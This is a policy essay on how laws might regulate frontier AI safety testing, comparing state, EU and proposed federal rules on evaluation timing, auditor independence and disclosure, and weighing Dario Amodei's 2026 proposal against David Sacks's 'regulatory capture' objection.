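Requiring named tests could also favour large companies. A compulsory trial costing $20 million would take 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue if that revenue were $10 billion, and 4% if it were $500 million. The revenue threshold in the state laws spares smaller firms this burden, but it also exempts them from the heaviest duties however capable their models are. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

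Letting developers choose their own tests also has a drawback, because a customer or regulator may learn very little from two compliant reports about which model is more dangerous. One developer could rate its model's biological risk as low after a multiple-choice quiz, and another could do so after months of laboratory trials. Both would have assessed the risk and published a summary. Even developers that run the same kind of hacking test have reported results for different numbers of attempts, so their scores aren't comparable.

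A law or agreement could fix some of this without naming a specific test. If every developer had to report how many attempts it allowed, which tools the model had and how long the testers worked, experts could at least see which results came from a serious effort. Developers could still switch to a harder test when the old one stopped being informative.

### Fixing the process and leaving the tests open

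That suggests the law could specify when testing happens, who does it and what the developer discloses, but not what the test contains. Such a law might require outside testing to finish before a company puts a model into broad internal use. It might also bar the developer from choosing or dismissing the tester, and require publication of methods and results within 30 days.

Parts of this already exist, but none of the five texts includes all of it. The EU provides for a report before release and for outside evaluators. Illinois requires an auditor with no financial interest in the developer and, by Carahsoft's account, a summary and redacted report within 30 days. The largest gap is in timing, because a report due at release can come weeks or months after a company starts using the model for its own research. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring regular summaries of the risks from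 internal use, but it doesn't require outside testers to finish before that use begins.

Exceptions can also undo a process rule. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU code lets a developer skip outside evaluators if it can't find a qualified one, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The article explains that similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. This makes sense for a minor update, but when models are near the maximum score on a benchmark, a much more capable model can score only slightly higher than its predecessor. If the old model solves 96% of a set of hacking puzzles and the new one solves 98%, their scores are comparable, even though the new model might be able to break into systems that the old one couldn't.

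Auditor independence is the hardest requirement to write into a rule. Two arguments for stricter rules on auditors come from the audit business. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both firms would benefit from rules that exclude cheap competitors. They are still probably right that auditors need stricter rules, since some auditors of hiring tools in New York City tested random numbers.

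Anthropic is trying a more intensive version, in which evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Embedded evaluators could see a model during training and ask staff about decisions that published reports leave out. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

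An evaluator with a large contract has a reason to keep its client happy. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Developers could instead pay into a fund that a regulator uses to hire evaluators. This wouldn't need an entirely new mechanism, because New York's law will charge large developers for oversight once it takes effect.

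A test can be independent, timely and fully published and still be poor. The EU code partly addresses this. In its safety and security chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This minimum rises as testing improves, without anyone having to amend the code. Cybench, for example, might have met it in 2024 but would be unlikely to now. However, someone must decide what the state of the art is, so a regulator with expert staff is still needed.

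### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law on 30 November 2026 that mostly follows this middle course. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices such as how developers test their safeguards and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

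The proposal goes further than all five existing texts by giving the government a say before a model is finished. It also covers internal use, where the existing laws are weakest. Its waiting period is more precise than most of their testing duties.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, usually by keeping competitors out. Anthropic is an interested party, and the danger is real if a law bases its requirements on what Anthropic can afford. Spending $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, which is 2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and 40% for one with $500 million.

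The objection is weaker against the rest of the plan. A compulsory wait would most hurt the company with the strongest model, and Anthropic is currently among the leaders. A law that does not specify tests would not force competitors to adopt Anthropic's methods, unlike a law that required Anthropic's preferred tests. Congress could reduce the remaining risk by scaling the cost of evaluation to a developer's size, or by paying part of it from a common fund.

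*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may be more willing to legislate, though the White House could still resist.

The plan's 90-day waiting period would not by itself ensure testing, because a developer could satisfy it by leaving the model idle. Congress would also have to give outside evaluators access from the first day and require their findings before the wait ends. If Congress takes up the plan, though, it will be tempted to pass only the waiting period, which is simple and easy to check.
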